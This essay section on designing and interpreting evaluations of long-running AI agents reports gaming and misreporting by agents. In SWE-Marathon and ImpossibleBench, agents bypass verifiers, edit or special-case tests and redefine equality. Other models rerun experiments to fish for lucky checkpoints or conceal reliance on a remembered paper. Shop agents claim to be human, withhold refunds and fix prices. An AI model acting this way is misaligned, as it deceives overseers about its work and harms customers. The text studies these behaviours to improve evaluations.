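### Getting more than one bit from a long run

A pass or fail verdict records little of what happens in a week of work. If a project has ten milestones in a fixed order and the agent stops at the first one it can't reach, the 11 possible results can carry up to 3.5 bits of information. Ten unrelated milestones could carry up to 10 bits, but the parts of one project are usually related. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), each step is a programming request with a budget of several hours, and the agent has to build on the code it wrote in earlier steps. That resembles real development, but a poor design in the first step can lower all the later scores.

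Bercovich would like tests to give something like a letter grade, to show how the quality of the work improves with time. The grade has to measure something that matters. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five prize-winning or highlighted AI papers, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to invent one that beat the older methods. They divided the five tasks into 39 sub-tasks, which usually tested the same method on different data. An agent running on GPT-5 beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the paper's own method. On average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, where "completed" means that it produced valid results, however poor. The figure therefore measures how far the agent got through the experiments, not how good its ideas were.

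ResearchGym also divides the agent's score by the human authors' score. This can give a high score to an agent that improves nothing. If the old method scores 80 and the authors' method scores 84, an agent that resubmits the old one gets 80/84, or about 95%. Dividing the agent's improvement by the human improvement is better because it gives that agent zero.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a test that suits this kind of score. Agents tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. They started from a method that took 3,290 steps and knew that a better one existed. The latest claimed human record is 2,600 steps, so an agent could save anywhere from 0 to 690 steps, or more if it beat the record.

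The starting point matters because a continuous score can't separate two agents that both make no progress. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly, where neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 could improve on the human record of 1.98 seconds. Fable brought the time down to 1.828 seconds, but it also gamed the rules, and people had to do a lot of regrading to find out how much of its progress was real.

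Scores like these also need a human result for comparison. METR (2026) observes that most benchmarks in which agents improve AI training methods either report no human baseline or report only what humans scored after 8 or 40 hours of work.

### What makes a task hard

Two tasks with the same pass rate can be hard for different reasons, and the experimenter may care about only one of those reasons. Bercovich wants the difficulty to be conceptual, so that the agent has to work out an approach, reason before acting and diagnose failures. Bercovich is more interested in 30 minutes of struggling with a problem than in 30 minutes of waiting for a program to compile.

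By this standard, making a task larger doesn't improve it. An agent that has to extract text from 500 images instead of 50 solves the same problem more times. Bercovich also dislikes tasks that require many small deliverables instead of the solution to one substantial problem.

Strict formatting requirements also lower the pass rate, but the failures they cause show only that the agent made a clerical error. Short timeouts are worse in one respect, because they can hide whether the agent was about to succeed. Bercovich suspects that a lot of useful information is lost this way. Tight limits on memory or processing power make results hard to reproduce, since an agent may pass a task on one set of machines and fail it on another that is almost identical. Bercovich also prefers to give agents full permissions on their computer, so that they don't spend their time getting around restrictions.

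METR, by contrast, wanted much of the difficulty in many of its tasks to come from mundane trouble, such as messy data, unhelpful search results and a broken programming environment, rather than from one tricky puzzle. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the evaluation. Someone who wants to know if an agent can solve an engineering problem should remove the mundane trouble, but someone testing whether it could run a project alone should leave it in, because the agent will meet it there too.

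A project can be hard because of its size, even if no step is conceptually difficult. If a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole project only about 36% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and it never corrects one. Such a project is a fair test of reliability. Experimenters should score the steps separately where they can, because the final failure doesn't show which step went wrong.

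Most very long projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks, rather than a distinct kind of challenge. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a month of software work splits fairly easily into smaller pieces. If long projects do split this way, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make steady progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly could itself take two months. A brief that already divides the project removes this part of the difficulty.

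People are poor at predicting which tasks are hard for agents. Bercovich notes that a model can compare a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days. But GPT-5 sometimes opened a simple text editor called nano, couldn't operate it and failed the task. Bercovich recommends running a proposed task five times with a leading model and looking for what the failures have in common.

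### A bar that keeps rising

Many tasks that Bercovich found reasonable when reviewing for the second version of Terminal-Bench would now be too easy. A simple compiler counts as a student project under the rules for the third version, although Carlini's compiler impressed many people in the same year.

METR's main measure of progress has had the same problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% success. A single result is most informative when the model has an even chance of success. But the method needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, and according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less.

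Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The task collection had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left too few hard tasks to show the limit of its ability.

Forecasts went out of date just as quickly. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Cotra thought that was much too low and expected more than 100 hours. An experimenter who spends three months preparing a task for today's models may find that the next model passes it easily.

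METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, though Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, acknowledge that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one addition, in which models design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Similarly, none of the six models met the standard for an employee on the work tasks that Hong set at Epoch AI. Both results show a limit on what current agents can do, but pass-or-fail verdicts don't show which model came closest.

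A test that nearly every agent fails can become more useful as agents improve. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, and people compare the results with a professional's work. When it was released, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 has reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. If all the projects were equally hard, each of the best agent's results would now give 0.63 bits of information on average, up from 0.17. The newer agents also had better scaffolds, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

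This is a good reason to make a reusable benchmark too hard for current agents, but it doesn't help someone who can do only one run.

### Twenty projects of 40 to 400 hours

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 20 software projects for *SWE-Marathon*, each of which they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The projects include cloning the chat service Slack and translating Kubernetes, a large system for running programs across many computers, into another programming language. The team tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, running each five times on every project. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

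In one project, the agent has to write a C compiler. This sounds like the sort of task that Terminal-Bench 3 generally excludes, but the agent's compiler has to pass 896 tests that compare it with GCC. For a goal like this, the difficulty depends mostly on the verifier.

Desai and colleagues found that the difficulty of long tasks is "hard to infer from the specification alone", so they ran leading agents on each candidate task a few times, typically three. Three attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. An agent that succeeds 37% of the time will fail all three about a quarter of the time. Reviewers also read the logs to see whether an agent had failed because of its own limits or because of unclear instructions or a broken environment.

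The team gave the agents between two and ten hours, depending on the project, and did not tell them the limit. Of 526 sampled failures that could be blamed on the agent, 42% were faulty programs, 31% were timeouts and 15% involved reward hacking. Some of the agents that timed out may have been about to succeed, which is Bercovich's worry about short limits.

Judging by the logs, many agents had stopped making progress. One scaffold, Terminus 2, accounted for 63 of the 83 timeouts the team examined closely, and 32% of its tool calls repeated an earlier call in the same run. In one run the agent made the same call 877 times in a row. When the team ranked the runs on each project by how much text the model processed, the fifth with the least text passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth with the most passed 8.3%.

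An agent that was repeating itself would probably have failed even with more time. But the comparison can't show how many other agents were doing useful work when time ran out, because struggling agents tend to process more text. Extending the limit for a sample of the timed-out runs would measure this directly.

Agents also tried to cheat. In 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, they took at least one step towards bypassing the verifier, and in 10.2% they submitted work that contained a bypass. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. These figures are minimums, because some cheating leaves no trace. The defences caught all 132 bypasses that the team identified.

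### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI used a recent discovery to set a harder goal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which agents must invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Their methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

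Epoch AI scored the results as a share of the improvement that SDPO had achieved. Sol reached 15%, but Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded both as failures.

Even a graded score needs interpretation. Sol's share was 35% before Epoch AI took into account that Sol's method made training much slower. The small improvement also seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to, so it is weak evidence of invention. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that a useless method would look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Epoch AI excluded these gains, but it had to check each result to find them.

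While Epoch AI was finishing the study, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye believe memory of the paper explains most of its score. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly.

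These models could do well on the task without inventing anything, so it no longer tested invention. It was still a useful test of carrying out a known idea, and none of the newer models matched the human result. Even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, its score was worse than the original. Failure is stronger evidence of trouble with execution when the agent already knows the answer. Testing invention again will require a newer discovery, or an unpublished one like those in the shadow evaluations.

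### Tasks that no agent can honestly pass

A task that can't be completed honestly doesn't measure capability, but it can measure an agent's tendency to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In one task, the correct answer to a counting problem was 2, but the altered test required 3. The instructions told agents to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a contradiction. Any agent that passed had therefore taken a shortcut.

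Zhong and colleagues used a language model to make two altered versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second one with a different expected result, so a program can pass both only by cheating. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, the team checked that neither the original human solution nor an empty submission passed the altered tests.

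GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. The second figure is stronger evidence of cheating, because an agent in a one-off task might believe that the test is right and the description is wrong, but that belief can't explain passing two tests that contradict each other. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, so the cheating rate on one kind of task is weak evidence of the rate on another.

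Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass, redefined when two values count as equal, or counted how often the program ran so that it could return a different output for the same input the second time. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

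The brief had a large effect on how often agents cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and report faulty tests. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Giving agents a specific phrase that would end the run and call for a person also reduced cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

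These models are from 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the design works with newer ones. The results are also a reason to give the agent an honest way to report failure when a goal is very hard, especially if the experimenters don't know whether anyone can reach it.

If a benchmark task is broken and therefore accidentally impossible, an honest agent will fail it, but an agent that cheats may get credit for solving it. When only one agent passes a task, the task's author should read that agent's log before concluding that it is the most capable.

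## How much the brief should leave unsaid

An honest agent can also fail a feasible task because the author left something it needed out of the brief. The experimenter can't tell from the result alone whether the agent lacked information or ability. A very detailed brief makes a pass hard to interpret too, because the agent may only have carried out a plan the author already worked out.

Many people write in more detail for an AI than they would for a person. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI. The professionals described the purpose to the colleague and left room to explore, but they gave the AI rigid step-by-step instructions because they expected it to read instructions literally and miss the intent. They never ran their instructions, so the study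 shows only what they believed. An experimenter who shares this belief may write a brief so detailed that the evaluation can't test whether the agent would have understood the intent without the detail.

Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by giving agents the same job with more and with less information. Several teams did this in 2026, but their tasks were much shorter than a week-long run.

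### Removing one piece of information at a time

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from benchmark tasks that leading models could already do, at least in part. A language model split each task's instructions into pieces of information and sorted the pieces into four kinds: the goal (what to produce), constraints (rules and thresholds), inputs (where the data are) and context. It also rated how much harm omitting each piece would do and how easily an agent could guess it. Software then rewrote the instructions with one or two pieces removed.

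The team sorted the new versions by running agents on each one several times, rather than relying on these ratings, and recording whether the agents always failed, sometimes succeeded or always succeeded. They also discarded versions that had become a different but complete task. For example, if someone removes the ages from a request for all users aged 18 to 34, an agent that lists every user has done what it was told.

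This left 285 versions from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code. The table shows the percentage of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts, averaged over four or five models.

| Missing information | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 60 | 91 |
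| Goal | 43 | 31 | 61 |
| Constraint | 33 | 43 | 75 |
| Input | 40 | 30 | 84 |
| Context | 83 | not tested | 81 |

These losses don't measure the effect of a typical omission, because the team chose the versions partly by how they affected agents' performance. Half of the MCP-Atlas versions were ones that agents had failed in every trial. The benchmarks also differ in which omissions hurt most, with missing constraints doing more damage than any other kind on MCP-Atlas and less than any other on TheAgentCompany.

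Pu and colleagues also let agents ask for the missing information, with a language model playing the user and answering only questions about what had been removed. On the MCP-Atlas versions that agents had always failed in the trials, the five models solved 8% to 14% without this help and 52% to 76% with it. Most of those failures were therefore due to the instructions rather than a lack of ability. The remaining gap is harder to interpret because some agents asked poor questions or none.

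A vague phrase can hurt an agent's performance more than a missing detail. One office task required spreadsheet headings in an exact shade, given by its code. The software used to alter the tasks could delete the code or replace it with "a specific shade of blue". Across 233 altered office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% after deletions and 19% after vague replacements. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase leads agents to guess confidently, whereas they may notice that a detail is missing.

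### Unstated rules

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored separately whether an agent finished the job and whether it followed the task author's rules. They wrote each of 48 tasks in one complete version and six incomplete versions, and ran five models on four scaffolds, for a total of 20,160 runs. Their term "context" includes the data sources that Pu and colleagues count as inputs.

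| Version of the task | Finished the job | Kept the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the brief left out the rules, none of 2,880 runs both finished the job and followed them. The scoring still applied the rules, and the agents had tools that let them break them. A careful agent might leave someone's credentials alone without being told, but the fact that every model scored zero suggests that the test mostly measured the effect of leaving the rules out. An experimenter who checked only whether the agents finished would have missed the problem.

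Huang and colleagues found that ambiguous instructions did less harm than missing ones, whereas Pu and colleagues found that vague replacements did more harm than omissions. In Huang's study, agents succeeded in 25% of runs when the goal was ambiguous, twice the rate when it was absent. The two results probably differ because many of Huang's ambiguous versions still listed or implied the right reading among several, while a vague phrase like "the file" gives the agent almost no information. An author who can't be exact should therefore list the possible meanings.

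Omissions can also change which model looks best. The two GPT models led when the instructions were complete but came fourth and fifth out of five on the incomplete versions. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask got no credit. The team estimated, though, that answering the questions would not have changed the models' average ranking.

### Guessing and asking

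Agents often act on a guess when a fact is missing. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 69 routine maintenance tasks for software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code. They worded each in 32 ways without changing the computer or the correct action. The instructions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared system.

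Agents acted in 71% of runs when the instructions named the exact target, and still acted in 60% when the instructions were vaguest about it. Among the runs in which agents acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 68% with an exact target to 9% with the vaguest. Vague wording about the action lowered that share less, from 51% to 29%. The models were mostly small and cheap, so stronger ones may be more careful, but the tasks were easy for anyone who knew which object the instructions' author meant.

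Whether an agent asks questions depends partly on the scaffold and partly on the brief. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 32% of runs on OpenAI's Codex scaffold and in 11% on another, OpenCode. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was sitting with it, waiting to answer, and in another that the user was very busy. It asked 266 questions in the first condition and 124 in the second. Being able to ask raised its average progress by 26 percentage points in the first and 17 in the second. If a brief doesn't state how disruptive a question would be, the experimenter can't tell whether a silent agent failed to detect the missing information or was avoiding an interruption.

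### When the missing information arrives

Experimenters sometimes notice an omission during a run and correct it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested how much the timing of the correction matters. They took 84 of the incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection and measured how many actions each model needed with complete instructions. In new runs, they inserted the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number, as a message from a user who had forgotten to mention it. The agents could not ask for it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

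| Benchmark and missing piece | Told at start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as those that had it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point was the first or second action. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents benefited even from information that came very late. On TheAgentCompany, timing made little difference, probably because the models mostly failed even with complete instructions.

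Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model. If V(0) is the value of having the information at the start and C(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depended on it, the value at time t satisfies

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

In the model, agents can't undo those actions. In practice, an agent can't unsend an email but can rewrite code, which may be why late information helped so much on SWE-Bench Pro. The paper's summary overstates the findings when it says that information arriving after the midpoint is worse than none, since the results for code repair contradict this. Each row of the table is also based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model.

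The experimenter can't count on the agent to ask for missing information in time. In a separate test with 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but putting the goal and any facts the agent can't find elsewhere in the first message is safer.

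### Method, standard and facts

An author can leave out how to do the work, how good the result must be, or facts about the situation, and each omission has a different effect on what the run can show. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment that combined all three. The team cut the instructions for professional tasks to 42% of their length on average, removing hints about how to approach the problem, details of the expected format, and directions to data in the attached files. Human experts judged GPT-5's work to be worse, and the team reports that the model struggled to work out the context. Because the team made all these cuts at once, the result doesn't show which omission mattered most.

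The author of a brief should usually leave out the method, since choosing it is often what the run is meant to test. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, had agents build software for seven stages of research on the behaviour of flies. Their early briefs included the scientists' own choice of algorithm, so the agents only had to follow instructions. When the researchers left out such details, agents often supplied the knowledge themselves. For example, one brief explained only that a leg is in "stance" when it touches the ground and in "swing" when it is lifted. In 10 of 12 attempts, the agents worked out that they should measure the leg's movement relative to the fly's body.

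More guidance didn't help agents complete the longest task correctly either. Horstmann and colleagues asked agents to do the whole analysis, giving them either only the final scientific goal or the briefs for all seven stages together. None of the 12 attempts produced a correct final result. With the long brief, nearly half the files that agents submitted for two of the stages broke its format rules, although the agents had followed the same rules when they did those stages separately.

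To check that the task is possible, an author still has to think through a method for completing it. METR's checklist lists the agent's prompt and the outline of steps separately, so the author can write the outline without showing it to the agent. The method belongs in the brief when success depends on using it, as in a chess tournament where the agents must choose their own moves.

The author should leave out the standard of success only to test the agent's judgement of quality. In one task in the fly study, the agent had to track 21 points on each fly's body, and it was given labelled examples and a numerical measure of error. In all 11 attempts where it made more than one version, its last version was better than its first, and in nine it submitted its best. In another task, it had to follow several flies through a video without any correct answers to compare with. All 12 attempts failed.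 The agent made more than one version in eight of them, and in six of those it submitted a version that was worse than an earlier one.

The tasks differ in difficulty as well as in the standard, since following several flies that cross paths is a hard visual problem. But Horstmann and colleagues also found that when they left success criteria out of a brief, the work tended to fall short of what later stages needed. Adding a measure and a target let agents check their own progress. If an experimenter wants to know whether an agent can write tracking software, the brief should include the standard. If the experimenter wants to know whether it can recognise bad tracking as a scientist would, the brief should leave the standard out, and the report should describe a failure as poor judgement, not poor programming.

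A brief is flawed if it leaves out necessary facts that the agent can't discover. Pu and colleagues' rating of how easily an agent could guess a piece of information is a useful guide. An agent can find an input file by listing the contents of a folder, so the brief can fairly omit its name. But the agent can't find the exact name the output file should have anywhere on the computer, so the brief has to give it. A colleague who hasn't seen the task can check for such gaps by trying to find every necessary fact using only the agent's accounts and tools.

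The exception is a test of whether agents notice a gap in the brief. The author then has to provide someone who can answer the agent's questions, and the scoring has to give credit for asking. Otherwise, the agent can pass only by guessing correctly.

### Completion conditions in coding products

In 2026, the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, added a feature that resembles an evaluation brief. The user types /goal followed by a condition, and the agent keeps working until the condition is met or something stops it.

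Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* recommends one measurable end state, a stated way to prove it, and a list of anything that must not change. For example, the condition might be that all the tests in a folder pass and no other test file changes. After each turn, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. If it is not yet met, the agent continues, using the smaller model's reason as guidance. The smaller model can't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what the agent has shown in the conversation.

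OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* lists six parts of a strong goal: the outcome, the evidence that will prove it, what must not get worse, which files and tools the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when it should stop and report that it is blocked. For example, a goal to bring a shop's checkout delay below 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark while the correctness tests still pass is stronger than "improve performance." Codex decides for itself when it has finished, but it is supposed to compare the goal with concrete evidence first, and using up the budget doesn't count as finishing.

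OpenAI also shows how to set a goal that may be only partly possible. In its example, Codex had to reproduce a finance paper whose original training data and random settings were unavailable. The goal required a report that separated what Codex had reproduced, only approximated, been unable to attempt and left uncertain. The brief for the shadow evaluations had no such option.

These commands are a useful model for evaluation briefs because the author has to decide on the evidence, the limits and an honest way to give up, but can still leave most of the method open. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* advises that the agent should know what "done" means before it starts.

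The companies designed the goal feature to help users get work done. An agent that reports a false test result might convince a checker that sees only the conversation, so an experimenter needs a separate verifier. Each "not yet met" message also includes a reason, which the experimenter should count as help. OpenAI advises users to specify how the agent chooses its next attempt, but doing this in an evaluation removes some of the evidence about how the agent plans. OpenAI also advises against using a goal when it is unclear what counts as finished. That makes sense for a product, but it would exclude every test of whether an agent can decide what is worth doing. Neither company's guide compares results with and without completion conditions.

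### One goal written four ways

The following example is constructed. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether an agent can raise money for charity from strangers. The agent has a computer, an email account and $100 for expenses. The experimenter could write any of these briefs:

1. *A vague wish.* "Raise some money for a good cause."
2. *A maximising goal.* "Raise as much money as you can for charity in 14 days."
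3. *A specific end state with conditions.* "Within 14 days, the named charity must have received at least $500 through its donation page, from at least ten people with no tie to this project. Do not email or message anyone who has not contacted you first. Make no false claims, and say that you are an AI. Do not donate your expenses money or pay anyone to donate. Staff will complete identity checks and CAPTCHAs if you ask, with no penalty. They will not donate, promote the appeal or suggest ideas. If you decide that the goal is out of reach, stop and report what you tried."
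4. *A list of steps.* "Open a page on this fundraising site. Write a 200-word appeal. Post it on these three forums, which allow appeals. Thank each donor within a day. Report the total after 14 days."

| Brief | Easiest way to satisfy it | What success would show | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wish | Collect a dollar from a member of staff | What the agent considers enough | Very little, because the agent may have thought that publishing a page was enough |
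| Maximising goal | Do anything and call the total the best possible | How much this agent raised with this audience, but not whether that is good | Nothing clear, because no total counts as failure |
| Specific end state | Find one community that welcomes appeals and interest ten of its members | The agent can find and persuade strangers with the stated help | The agent couldn't do it under these rules, if a person could have |
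| List of steps | Carry out each step badly | The agent can follow instructions and operate the websites | Which step stopped it, or that the author's plan doesn't raise money |

The maximising goal is the most likely to produce mass emails and exaggerated claims, because every extra message might bring in another dollar. This goal could be useful in a study of what agents do under pressure, but some of the pressure would come from the brief's wording. The AI Village's real fundraisers also had open-ended goals.

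The specific brief lets the agent choose the audience, message and website. It supplies the facts the agent can't find out, such as which charity the experimenter has in mind and what the staff will do. The minimum of ten donors prevents a single generous stranger from deciding the result.

It still has weaknesses. People may give because an AI raising money is a novelty, which would make the donations weak evidence of the agent's skill at fundraising. The staff also have to check the total with the charity and ask donors about any ties to the project, since the agent's own report is not enough. The ban on unsolicited messages may make $500 unrealistic for an account with no followers. The experimenter should find out whether a capable person could raise that sum under the same rules before treating a failure as evidence about the agent.

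If the agent fails, the experimenter can give a fresh copy the same target and conditions, plus the list of steps. If the copy then raises the $500, the first agent probably had trouble planning, though the copy may just have met more generous strangers.

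## How much of the observed behaviour comes from the brief

An agent told to raise as much money as possible also has a reason to exaggerate. If researchers then report that the agent lied, the lie may reflect something about the model, or mostly the order it was given. The same doubt applies to reports that agents formed cartels, blackmailed somebody or cooperated. An agent's behaviour depends on its goal, the actions open to it, the other characters in the scenario and what it believes about its situation, and the experimenter usually chose most of these.

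Evaluators can see how much the model matters by running several models under the same brief, and how much the brief matters by running one model under several briefs. Most of the well-known stories about misbehaving agents come from experiments that changed both the model and the brief at once, or changed neither.

### A shopkeeper told to make a profit

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a joint experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions made it the owner of a vending machine and included the line "Your task is to generate profits from it". They also included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

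The shop lost money, and the agent did not act like someone trying to make a profit. Staff talked it into discount codes, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

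Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to give customers what they asked for. If so, the generosity is fairly good evidence of a disposition, because it persisted despite instructions to do the opposite. But the customers were Anthropic staff, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, and Anthropic expected stronger instructions to reduce the problem.

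Part of the brief was also untrue. It told the agent that its messages were emails, but they went through Slack, an office chat service. Nobody told the agent that its wholesaler was Andon Labs, either. Overnight on 31 March the agent began claiming to be a person, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this, but notes that the agent had discovered some of the deceptions. They therefore remain a possible cause, which a truthful brief would have ruled out.

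The shop did much better in the second phase, and weeks that ended in a loss largely disappeared. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), the agent now ran on newer models (Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5) and had rewritten instructions, a customer database, a better web browser and a display of what it had paid for each item. It also had an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was an instruction to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. But the staff had also grown tired of asking for deals, and the team kept adjusting the set-up throughout, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

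Adding a manager was the closest Project Vend came to testing the effect of more pressure to earn money. Afterwards, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects the shop may have made money in spite of the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper. The added pressure seems to have changed the form of the shop's generosity more than the amount.

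Some of the agents' lapses had nothing to do with motives. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. The manager cancelled it as soon as a staff member mentioned the law. An observer who saw only the contract might have reported that the agents were willing to break the law for profit.

Andon Labs has since moved to larger businesses. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had installed seven vending machines. Kapoor and colleagues describe the third phase of Project Vend, in which an agent called Luna received a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, the power to hire people, and instructions to make a profit. A talk listed by AI Engineer (2026) adds a café in Stockholm, where an agent also interviewed and recruited staff. These businesses differ in many ways, so they show the variety of things agents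 do when told to make a profit, but they can't isolate the effect of that instruction.

### A simulated shop and an order to maximise

Vending-Bench 2, also from Andon Labs, simulates the same kind of business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to cope with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

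Here the brief is much more forceful. A Sky News report from February 2026, reposted in V2 Radio's *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives it as "Do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017, Gemini 3 made $5,478 and GPT-5.2 made $3,591. Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6*, another repost, describes some of Claude's methods. Claude congratulated itself on saving hundreds of dollars through "refund avoidance". In the Arena version, where agents run competing machines, it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. When a rival ran short of Kit Kats, Claude raised its own price for them by 75%, as many human shopkeepers would.

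The two shops seem to show opposite faults:

| | Project Vend, first phase | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Generate profits | Do whatever it takes to maximise the balance |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Customers | Real people who kept asking for favours | Simulated |
| Main fault | Gave away money | Withheld refunds and fixed prices |

The Sky News report partly attributes the behaviour to the wording of the instruction, but the model and the customers changed at the same time. The agent may also have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Claude World, a fan site that summarises Andon Labs' account, reports that Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" and that this is why Andon Labs was not particularly concerned.

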